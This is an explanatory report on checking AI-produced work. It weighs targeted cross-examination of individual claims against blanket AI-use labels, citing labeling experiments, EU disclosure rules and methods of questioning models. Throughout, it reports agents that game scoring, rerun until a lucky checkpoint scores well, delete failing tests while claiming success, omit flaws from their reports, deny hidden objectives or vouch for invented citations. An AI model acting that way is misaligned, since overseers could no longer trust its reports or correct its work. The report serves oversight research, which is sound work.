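# Targeted Cross-Examination and Blanket Disclosure in the Oversight of AI-Produced Work

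## The problem of checking AI-produced work

AI systems now write reports, code, legal briefs and research papers, and whoever receives this work has to decide whether to rely on it. An overseer is the person or system that makes that decision, such as an editor with a manuscript, an engineer reviewing a code change, or a program that accepts or rejects another program's output. The overseer treats a piece of work as a set of claims. A claim is a single statement that is either right or wrong and that someone can check separately. The overseer has to find the wrong ones, usually with far too little time to check them all.

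Checking AI-produced work is often slow. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) notes that when an AI agent searches the web and compiles a long synthesis of a research literature, a single claim can take hours to verify, and one report may contain hundreds. The researchers gave PhD-level specialists reports on questions from their own fields and hid among the claims some that the researchers already knew to be true or false. Without help, the specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the figure mostly reflects how well specialists catch errors and would not carry over to a report in which nearly everything is true. Still, it shows that even motivated specialists can miss many errors in their own fields.

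Checking also takes up part of the time that AI saves. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. Codreanu, quoted in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, says that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The supply of peer reviewers in academic publishing is also under strain. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites figures from the publisher Elsevier, whose submissions rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In one large submission system, scholars accepted 43% of review invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024.

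The overseer usually sees only the finished product. A manager can question a human analyst about a report, but Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond fabrication* that readers of an agent's report often never see the code, logs and intermediate files behind it. This stored record of how the work was done is called the trace. Jarmak (2026) describes a similar problem for software reviewers in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, where a reviewer looks at a short list of changed lines after all the automatic tests have passed. The reviewer may be unable to tell whether the tests exercised the behavior that matters, or whether the riskiest decisions are even visible. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that even with full access, reviewers cannot realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis or recover every source.

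The writing also gives little help in deciding where to look. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked three AI tools reporters' questions about 300 documents on TikTok litigation and policy. At least one unsupported statement appeared in 30% of the outputs, and the text sounded authoritative regardless of the evidence behind it. Asking a model to attach a confidence score to each statement helps unevenly. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that such scores separated right from wrong answers well on short trivia questions, but within biographies, supported claims scored only modestly higher than contradicted ones. Polished writing may even mislead. Achim cites research finding that, among manuscripts written with AI help, more sophisticated writing is associated with lower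 publication success, the reverse of the pattern in papers that people wrote unaided.

### Disclosing and questioning

One response is blanket disclosure, a statement such as "written with AI, may contain mistakes" that applies equally to every claim in a piece of work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, includes one among its closing declarations: "AI tools were used for translation, development of simulation code", and for formatting figures and tables. Readers learn from this which tasks involved AI, but not which simulation results to doubt.

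Targeted cross-examination means asking questions about a particular claim that would probably get different answers if the claim were false than if it were true. Suppose a hospital has asked an AI agent to test two programs that forecast daily admissions, and the agent reports that Program B has an average error of 4.2 patients a day. The overseer could ask which test run produced the 4.2, open that run's output file, and ask for Program A's error over the same dates. The program, dates and file should all agree if the number is right, but will probably conflict somewhere if the agent took it from another run.

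The term "cross-examination" comes from the courtroom, and *LM vs LM* (2023) applied the practice to language models. In that method, an examiner model spends several turns questioning the model that made a claim, looking for inconsistencies that imply the claim is false. This report uses the term more broadly and does not require a conversation. It includes tracing a number back to the run that produced it and having a second model attack one step of an argument, because each targets a particular claim.

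Many practices lie between these two extremes. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) proposes a reporting checklist in which each item guards against a specific failure. Of the 24 research systems it covers, 88% came with a statement of where humans had stepped in and 83% with released code. Only 38% came with execution traces or with random seeds, the starting numbers that let someone else repeat a run exactly. A published trace is a disclosure about the whole work, but readers can also use it to question a single number. Other intermediate practices include confidence scores on individual statements and notes marking which figures a person has checked.

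### A report with 200 claims

Invented numbers for the hospital report can make the remaining terms exact. The report contains 200 checkable claims, of which 10 are false, and the overseer has time to check 30 in full. The overseer does not know which claims are false and in practice would not know how many are. The example assumes that a full check always settles whether a claim is true, which is optimistic given the specialists' results in *DeepFact*. It also treats every claim as equally important and equally quick to check.

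Now suppose the overseer has some quicker method of raising suspicion, such as one short question about each claim, and that it flags 6 of the 10 false claims and 19 of the 190 true ones. Three quantities describe it:

- The detection rate is the share of false claims that the method flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of true claims that it flags, here 19 out of 190, or 10%.
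- The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 6. It measures how far a flag should raise suspicion of a claim.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, takes a simple form when one works with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds that a claim is false are the ratio of false claims to true ones. Before any questioning, they are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19, which is a probability of 5%. A flag multiplies these odds by how many times more often the method flags false claims than true ones, which here is 6. The odds become 6 to 19, a probability of 24%. The counts give the same result, since 6 of the 25 flagged claims are false.

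The method is six times as likely to flag a false claim as a true one, but about three quarters of the claims it flags are still true because true claims heavily outnumber false ones. It also misses four false claims among the 175 it doesn't flag, so the probability that an unflagged claim is false is about 2.3%, down from 5% before flagging.

A high detection rate means little by itself. A method that flagged 9 of the 10 false claims and 171 of the 190 true ones would have a detection rate and a false alarm rate of 90% each. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, so a flag would not change the odds that a claim is false.

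A reviewer can combine flags from two methods by multiplying their ratios, but only if the methods err independently. If a second method with a ratio of 6 also flagged a claim, the odds would rise to 36 to 19, or about 65%. If the second method just repeated the first method's judgments, the odds would stay at 6 to 19. For the same reason, *Managing Verification Debt* warns that repeated agreement among models is not independent evidence.

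Leverage is the number of errors found for a fixed amount of the overseer's checking time. Here the overseer has time for 30 full checks, which would find 1.5 errors on average if the overseer picked claims at random. Asking questions and reading the answers uses some of that time. If questioning takes as long as 10 full checks, 20 remain. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026), a theoretical study of inference under limited attention, describes the same constraint in systems that retrieve evidence automatically, where a search can easily find many plausible sources but a person can read and cross-check only a few.

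### Four kinds of error

A method's detection rate depends on the kind of error, since a question that exposes one kind may not expose another. Four kinds of error require different questions.

An invented fact refers to something that does not exist. The hospital report might cite a clinical trial that nobody ran, which a reader could check by looking for the trial. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes 100 fabricated citations that reviewers missed at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. An automated tool flagged them, but according to the study, it would have missed seemingly correct citations that subtly misrepresent their source.

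Misattribution means reporting a real value as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run. The 4.2 might be Program A's error, for example. Because the number does exist, it is more useful to ask which run produced it than whether it exists. In an example from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a research agent's paper reported a result of 0.1000. The value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, and human annotators judged that the number came from the wrong source. About four in five of the unsupported numbers in their hand-labeled sample were real values that had been misattributed.

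A conclusion can also go beyond its evidence even when every number is correct. From tests at a single hospital, the agent might conclude that Program B will forecast better everywhere. Most of the errors that Hagar and colleagues found were of this kind. The tools added characterizations that the documents did not support and turned one person's attributed opinion into a general statement. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight AI systems carry out 100 research tasks each. An AI judge, which they had calibrated against experts, examined the full record of every run and found a conclusion that the method did not support in 77.5% of them. Looking up the figures will not reveal such errors. The overseer has to ask what else would need to be true for the conclusion to follow, and whether anyone tested it.

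When a report omits something, an overseer has no sentence to question. For example, Program B may have failed badly during the winter flu season without the report mentioning it. In the study by Fei and colleagues, 62.2% of the runs left out critical limitations. In InnovationEval, a case study that Alfaqeeh and colleagues summarize, agents trained many near-identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Most of the claimed improvement disappeared once the researcher removed the selection that went beyond the task's terms. An overseer would have had to ask how many runs there were and what happened to the ones that weren't submitted.

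In the 200-claim example, an omission counts among the 10 false claims only if the missing fact makes a stated claim false, as with the claim "Program B forecasts better all year round." An omission that leaves every stated claim true is not among the 200, so the overseer could check them all without finding it.

### Honest mistakes and knowing misreporting

Any of the four kinds can arise by mistake or with knowledge of the truth. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) illustrates the difference with a soccer referee who relies on the linesmen to call offside. A referee who passes on their mistaken call is honest but not truthful. Agents that delegate work can be in the same position. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

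In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure lying separately from inaccuracy in language models. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true, and inaccuracy as holding a false belief. Because it is disputed whether models have beliefs in the human sense, they treat the answer a model gives consistently when asked neutrally as its belief. They then compare that answer with what the model states in a situation that rewards a falsehood. Across the models they tested, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but no more honest. The benchmark covers only false statements, not deceptive omissions.

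Outside such a test, the two are hard to tell apart. A user whose complaint appears in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. The agent may have lost track of the file, or its working notes may have recorded the omission. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) also notes that a report can misdescribe what the agent observed or produced even when the task succeeded.

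Sometimes the trace shows that the agent had the correct information. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work but still reported its original conclusion. They attribute this to the design of the systems, which did not force the agent to revise its report after it had written down the flaw. The result is therefore weaker evidence of deceit than it first appears, though the final report misleads its reader whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

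Where an overseer can find a correction depends on whether the model made an honest mistake or knowingly misreported. A model that made an honest mistake may have no better answer to give, however well someone questions it, so the overseer has to consult the files, the sources or another expert. If the model knowingly misreported, it can already produce the correct answer, or the trace contains it, and the overseer can design questions to bring it out.

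## What a general disclosure tells readers, and how they respond

An overseer often learns that AI was involved before reading the work's claims, from a label beside an image, a mark in a file or a sentence at the top of an article. These notices describe how the work was made, but readers often use them to judge whether it is true. Several experiments have measured what happens when they do.

### Labels, hidden marks and written statements

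A visible label shows only that a person or a program classified the item as AI-made. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2025) compared the rules of large social media platforms as of March 2025. YouTube asked uploaders to declare synthetic content, Meta also read information stored in the image file, and X had no uniform label. A label doesn't show how much AI contributed or whether the content is true, and the classification can be wrong. Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI Info" after users complained that it had falsely flagged their images.

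Watermarks and signed metadata are mainly for software to read. A watermark is a visible or invisible pattern in the content itself. Signed metadata is a record of a file's origin and editing history, with a cryptographic signature that ties it to the file. Several platforms have adopted a standard for such records from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A valid signature certifies the record of origin but not the content, since someone can publish a genuine, signed photograph with a false caption. A missing mark is even weaker evidence, because a screenshot strips out the metadata and some generating tools never add any.

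Written statements can describe the division of work more fully. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) adapted statements from real newsrooms for *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of news readers. One statement said that AI had helped with "content structuring, language refinement, and fact-check suggestions" and that a human journalist had reviewed, edited and approved everything. Readers learn which stages involved AI and that someone approved the result, though they have only the publisher's word for it. They still don't know which facts the journalist looked up or whether any needed correcting.

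### What European law now requires

The European Union now requires some of these disclosures. Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and the European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) about two weeks earlier. According to the Commission's summary, companies that provide AI systems must make sure people know when they are interacting with one and add machine-readable marks to generated content. Organizations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text published on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control.

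According to the law firm Reed Smith, the transition period for the machine-readable marks ran until December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market. Providers do not have to mark content from before August. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also agree to mark content in several layers, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

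The exemption for reviewed text is potentially wide. The Act lifts the duty where the text "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" (quoted by Pinsent Masons) and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The guidelines narrow this somewhat. According to Stephenson Harwood, they require substantive review rather than a cursory check, and the exemption ends if AI materially changes the text after the editor signs off.

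A reader in the EU therefore can't conclude from a missing label that a person wrote an article, because AI may have written every sentence and an editor may have approved them all. The editor's approval doesn't show that each claim is true, since even the specialists in *DeepFact* missed many errors in their own fields. The disclosure duty for text covers only publications, so the hospital in the earlier example could circulate its forecasting report internally without a notice.

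### Why a label cannot rank the claims in one document

Suppose the hospital nevertheless prints "written with AI, may contain mistakes" on the cover. If the overseer treats the notice as a flag, it flags all 10 of the report's false claims and all 190 true ones, so the detection rate and the false alarm rate are both 100%:

likelihood ratio = (10/10) ÷ (190/190) = 1

A general disclosure does not help the overseer choose which 30 claims to check in full, so the overseer will do no better than picking them at random. Better wording would not change this. A notice that gave the exact error rate ("5% of the claims in this report are false") would help the overseer decide whether to check the report at all, but not which claims to check first.

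A label can help readers tell which documents are more likely to contain errors. For example, an editor might receive two reports of 200 claims each, one written by AI with 10 false claims and one written by a person with 4. A label on the AI report would cover 10 of the 14 false claims (71%) and 190 of the 386 true ones (49%), a likelihood ratio of about 1.45. Checking 30 claims in the labeled report would find 1.5 errors on average, compared with 0.6 in the other.

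That advantage comes entirely from the difference in error rates. If AI-written reports were as accurate as human ones, the ratio would be 1 again, and if they were more accurate, the editor should start with the unlabeled report. An editor who doesn't know the two rates can't tell from the label which report to start with. The label is also uninformative once every document carries it, or when the overseer already knows who did the work. The hospital commissioned its report from an AI agent, so it would learn nothing from a label on the cover.

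A label might also help indirectly, by prompting people to read every claim more carefully and so catch more of the false ones, even though it doesn't identify which claims are false. This effect depends on how readers react.

### What labels do to belief

Readers commonly respond to a general disclosure by rating all of the work slightly lower. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, formatted like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with an icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". These readers rated the article's accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale than the other half did, a difference of about 4% of the scale's range. They were also less interested in the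 policy, but no less supportive of it and no more worried about online misinformation in general.

The label did not change the text, so the lower ratings could not have reflected additional errors. Trusting every claim less by the same amount does not help a reader find where the article might be wrong. The label lowered ratings less among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI, so the effect may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the technology.

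In other settings, labels have almost no effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average, the messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Although 92% of the participants who saw a label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on attitudes, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share the message.

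The researchers acknowledge that the word "expert" may have offset some of the suspicion a plainer label would have aroused. They also corrected the factual errors in the messages beforehand, so the experiment could not show whether a label helps people notice errors.

*Visible sources and invisible risks* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tested how an AI label affects the credibility of both true and false posts. GPT-4 wrote eight short posts on food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated rumors that experts had debunked. Each post appeared at random with or without a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". A total of 433 people on a Chinese survey platform rated the posts' credibility from 1 to 5.

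The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false posts by about 0.71. Without the notice, readers rated true posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones, according to the study's statistical model. With it, the ratings did not differ significantly. The notice still raised the credibility of false posts among readers with more negative attitudes toward AI, though by less on one of the two topics.

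Lin and Zhang suggest that people think of machines as objective, which makes false claims sound more factual, while true explanations lose some of the credit that readers would give a human expert. They didn't test this idea. The study also used only eight posts, and a pretest had kept false posts only if their credibility ratings were low, so those ratings had more room to rise than to fall. The size of the effect may well differ for other material.

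Höltervennhoff and colleagues set a task closer to an overseer's. In a study later published as *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), they asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to identify false claims among 24 simulated social media posts, each with an image and a caption. Half of the images were AI-generated and the rest were human-made, and half of the posts of each kind contained a false claim. A control group saw no labels, another group saw every AI image correctly labeled, and the rest saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

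Labels helped participants judge the posts that worry regulators most, which are false claims with AI images. Participants rejected 82.1% of these claims in the control group and 84.9% in the two groups that saw labels. But participants who saw labels also rejected more true claims with AI images and accepted more false claims with human-made images.

The measures from the hospital example apply here if judging a claim false counts as flagging it. Participants flagged 72% of the false claims with or without labels. They flagged 57% of the true claims without labels and 59% with them, so the likelihood ratio of their judgments fell from about 1.26 to about 1.22. The drop is small and only just statistically significant. But the researchers were testing whether labels would make people concentrate harder on the truth of every post, and the difference went in the opposite direction.

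### What readers infer from a missing label

Participants who saw labels became more likely to believe false claims accompanied by human-made images, which had no label when the labeling was correct. Such posts include real photographs cropped or taken out of context. The most likely explanation is an implied truth effect, in which readers who see warnings on some items assume that the others have passed a check. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, cite earlier research in which the effect persisted after participants read an explanation of the labeling policy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also consider a simpler possibility, that looking out for AI distracts people from older forms of deception.

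Mistakes in labeling add to the problem. One group saw faulty labeling, with a third of the AI images left unlabeled. Its participants were more inclined to believe claims accompanied by AI images than participants in the correctly labeled group were. This made them more accurate about true claims and less accurate about false ones.

Readers can also disregard a credit line or not notice it. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025), 2,870 British adults read a real news article with either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. Without a credit or label, 47.2% of those shown the real photograph thought it was AI-generated, and 45.8% of those shown the AI image thought the same. When the real photograph carried the agency's credit, 42.9% still thought it was AI-generated. Readers who believed the image was AI-generated were about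 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the image was a real photograph.

An overseer could make the same inference about documents, and be less careful with reports that arrive without a notice when others have one. Reports without a notice may still have been written with AI. Their authors may have omitted the notice or, for published text in the EU, an editor's review may have made it unnecessary.

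These experiments measure what people believe, and none counts the errors readers find in a document. Wang and colleagues and Lin and Zhang collected ratings of accuracy or credibility, and Gallegos and colleagues mainly measured changes of opinion. Höltervennhoff and colleagues came closest by asking participants to pick out false claims. But each claim was a separate post, half were false, and the median participant finished the survey in ten minutes, which left little time to look anything up. A direct test would give readers a long document with known errors, show half of them the disclosure, and count how many errors each group found in a fixed time.

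### The case for disclosing anyway

The best argument for a general disclosure is that it takes little effort. An author writes a single sentence, whether the document has 20 claims or 2,000, while every targeted question takes someone's time. Even a small benefit could justify including the disclosure.

A general disclosure can also give readers a reason to start checking. A reader who doesn't know that an agent wrote a report has no reason to ask for the agent's logs, so some of the more effective methods depend on an earlier disclosure. It is less clear how often disclosures prompt checking. In the study by Prajod and colleagues, readers looked up sources more often when an article disclosed AI use. But in the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, people who saw a label on an AI-generated image said they were slightly less likely to seek more information about the post.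 The label had already lowered their belief in the post, and perhaps they saw no point in looking further.

A disclosure can also assign responsibility. The fuller statements that Prajod and colleagues tested gave an address for reporting errors, which participants saw as a step toward accountability. Similarly, under the exemption in Article 50, a publisher can leave out the label only if someone takes editorial responsibility for the text. A bare "may contain mistakes" notice names nobody who will answer for the mistakes and could leave readers thinking that finding them is their job.

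Finally, readers may have a right to know how a text was produced. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of the participants who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. In the much smaller study by Prajod and colleagues, 24 of 34 participants thought governments should regulate AI disclosure in news. Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, cite earlier research that found readers want to know about AI use even after a human has reviewed the text, when European law no longer requires disclosure. The argument from a right to know would hold even if labels never helped anyone find an error, but it assumes that authors disclose honestly.

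### Whether more detail would help

A defender of disclosure might reply that these labels were too vague. Prajod and colleagues tested this by comparing articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and excluded six who missed or skipped the disclosure in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. Each participant read four articles in each of three sessions. The first session had no disclosures, and the other two had either one-line or detailed disclosures, depending on the participant's group. After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source, and they believed their tokens were limited.

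Participants spent a token to check the source of 31% of the articles without a disclosure, 42% of those with a one-line disclosure and 46% of those with a detailed one, so the extra detail added little. Some of the increase over articles without a disclosure may have come from the order of the sessions, because the session without disclosures always came first. In interviews, 22 participants said they had spent a token out of interest in the topic, 19 because of trust, and eight because they had reached the last article. A token revealed only the source's headline and the news organization's logo, which is too little to verify a claim.

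Detailed statements also made participants less willing to subscribe to the outlet. They said they would subscribe after 50% of the sessions without disclosure, 44% of those with a one-line disclosure and 28% of those with a detailed one. Detailed disclosure lowered trust in the articles only for lifestyle news. Even so, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed version, and many suggested a short notice that readers could expand.

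Kusters and colleagues showed 32 readers four ways of presenting the detail: a text notice, a timeline of who did what, a timeline of editorial tasks, and a chatbot with a menu of questions about how the article came about. The text notice was the least effective at conveying how people and AI had shared the work. The chatbot gave the most in-depth information but took 150 seconds per trial, compared with 110 to 116 for the others. These times include answering a questionnaire.

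Both timelines could also mislead readers. The timeline of who did what made mostly human articles seem more AI-written, and the timeline of editorial tasks made mostly AI-written articles seem more human. The study measured how well readers understood the production process and did not test whether they could find errors.

More detail about the process helps an overseer choose between claims only if the description differs from one claim to another. Suppose the hospital report came with a note showing which 120 of its 200 claims an analyst had looked over, and 8 of the 10 errors were among the other 80. A "not yet reviewed" flag would then cover 80% of the false claims and 38% of the true ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. Thirty full checks among those 80 would find three errors on average, twice as many as thirty checks at random across the report. However, the experiments on missing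 labels suggest that readers might assume the 120 reviewed claims were all correct, when two of them are false.

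## Asking the model about its own work

An overseer who wants to know which claims to doubt can ask the model that wrote them. A question takes seconds to type, and the model may have information that isn't in the report, such as how many test runs it discarded. Sometimes the overseer doesn't have to ask, because the model has already written down what went wrong.

### What agents disclose without a question

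Some agents record a shortcut in their working notes and leave it out of the final report. This happened in InnovationEval, the case study in which agents submitted the best of many near-identical training runs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a better training technique. Random variation alone can make the best of many such runs look like an improvement. The transcripts show that both models recognized this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions that happened to score well. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in its write-up, but only briefly and for some of the metrics, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its own.

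Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye point out that neither write-up was directly untrue, and say they could not tell whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused or just incoherent.

Other agents have been more forthcoming. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that works on problems a scoring program can grade. Agents in this system exploited a flaw in the scoring on four occasions, and in two of them the agents disclosed the exploit in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. In one of these two cases, the task was to build a neural network that adds ten-digit numbers with as few parameters (adjustable values) as possible. The agent moved four parameters into the code as fixed constants and reported a network with one parameter, where a strict count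 gave five. In the other, the task was to search telescope data for planets passing in front of stars. The agent wrote in its notebook that "extra credit lies in uncapped single events and duo transits" and submitted 279 of them.

The notebook entry was the only fully unprompted disclosure, since the agents on the addition task disclosed the loophole when Ganesan's system asked them for review risks. Ganesan describes reading the notebooks as a low-effort way to detect exploits. Four incidents are too few to estimate how often this works, and they include only the exploits that Ganesan eventually found.

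Serious overstatement seems uncommon in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the research organization Transluce used an AI judge to examine thousands of real coding sessions. The judge found that agents severely oversold their success in 1.8% of the sessions in a public dataset and 0.1% of Transluce's own. In one session, an agent noted in its private reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but its summary said it had converted the tests successfully. A user who read only the summary would have had no reason to ask about the missing test.

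An unprompted disclosure points the overseer to a specific problem. The lack of one is weak evidence that the work is sound, because agents in both InnovationEval and the coding sessions recorded problems that their summaries left out.

### Asking for a full account

The overseer could instead ask for a general account of everything that went wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to give such an account, called a confession, on request after its normal answer. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on the task therefore keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets more for admitting it.

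A confession has three parts. The model first lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed. It then analyzes whether the answer followed each one, and finally lists any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. These labels could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, the model marked this instruction as not followed and explained that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

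On tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed is higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

The method assumes that admitting a failure is easier than lying about it convincingly. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training on the main answer then favors the trick. A false denial in the confession might also fool the grader half the time. But if the model used a trick, it is easy for the model to show how the trick worked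 and for the grader to verify this. An honest confession earns a higher reward than a false denial if it convinces the grader more than half the time.

An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports this. The tasks required sentences of particular lengths, and the grader counted words poorly. During training, the model learned to fool the grader in its main answers, so the grader detected fewer violations. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model confessed nearly every time it had broken the instructions.

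Almost all the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. OpenAI describes such errors as typically benign because the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. That reassures a developer looking for deceptive models, but an overseer needs to find the errors whatever their cause. If the hospital's agent copied the 4.2 from the wrong file without noticing, it would probably report in its confession that it had followed every instruction.

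Confessions may also omit problems that the requested format doesn't cover, even if the model answers everything in it honestly, as Barak and colleagues warn. In a follow-up analysis of a newer version, training generally made the model more likely to state that its bad behavior had broken an instruction, but it appeared to make confessions worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of these cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring too well.

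OpenAI presents the method as a proof of concept, with training on a relatively small scale. An overseer can ask any model for the same three lists, but the results come from models trained to produce them. Asking a model without that training may still be worthwhile, since the request for review risks revealed the loophole in the addition task, but its miss rate may not be as low.

### Asking one specific question

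When an overseer suspects something specific, a direct question is quicker to ask and to answer. But a model that misreported its work may lie again when questioned. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites earlier research in which OpenAI's o1 mostly denied its misconduct when asked follow-up questions.

The researchers tested whether a small amount of training could change this. They had GPT-4.1 generate 385 high-school-level questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, which made 770 examples. In each example, a user asks whether the previous answer was true, and the model honestly says whether it was. None of the examples concerns secret goals. After fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on them, the researchers gave it long tasks, some of which came with a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. They then asked the model directly whether it had a hidden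 objective.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model averaged 0.98 out of a possible 1. When there was no hidden objective, the fine-tuned model falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. In terms of the hospital example, its detection rate was about 96% or 97% and its likelihood ratio was around 100 or higher, compared with 6 in the earlier calculation.

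The researchers got the most detail by starting with a multiple-choice question and then asking for increasingly open-ended answers. When they dropped the opening question and made the next one more open-ended, the model denied or refused more often. Asking whether the model had done anything harmful worked less well than asking directly about hidden objectives, partly because some of the objectives were undesirable but not obviously harmful.

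There are two reasons not to expect a ratio of 100 when asking a model about a report. First, the information the researchers wanted was in the model's own instructions, so the experiment tested willingness to admit something, not ability to notice an error. Second, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes that a model told to deceive may be playing a role, with no intention of its own to mislead, which complicates the evaluation of follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?". A model that had started misreporting without such an instruction might answer differently.

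### When a model vouches for its own inventions

*Mata v. Avianca* is the standard example of what can go wrong. The plaintiff was suing an airline in federal court in New York, and in March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion of June 22, 2023, one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether a decision called *Varghese* was a real case and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

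The cases did not exist, and when the court ordered the lawyers to file copies of the decisions, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also generated. Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm and criticized them for standing by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed.

Schwartz asked a specific question, but the answer gave him almost no information. ChatGPT could not search either database, so its answer came from the same process that had produced the false citations. It would presumably have answered "yes" about a real case too, which makes the likelihood ratio of a "yes" about 1. Searching for *Varghese* in either database would have shown within minutes whether the case was real.

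Recent models can also give unreliable accounts of their work. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports an exchange that Sánchez had with Fable 5 in September 2026 while preparing a paper on AI errors. The model supplied accurate tables from the result files but also invented statements about how the study worked, and it presented both in the same confident tone. When Sánchez challenged inconsistencies, Fable 5 gave assurances. It acknowledged the problem only after Sánchez had checked the source documents and no longer needed the admission, writing, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." A single exchange can't show how often this happens.

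### Withdrawing correct answers

A challenge can also make a model abandon a correct claim. A recantation is a model's withdrawal of a claim, true or false, under questioning, and a false recantation is the withdrawal of a true claim. Researchers were already documenting this effect in 2023 by having models commit to an answer, challenging it and counting the retractions.

A model is sometimes right to change its answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a correct answer when a user pushes back without new information from correcting a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. As the paper's title suggests, training models simply to stand firm may make them worse at accepting corrections.

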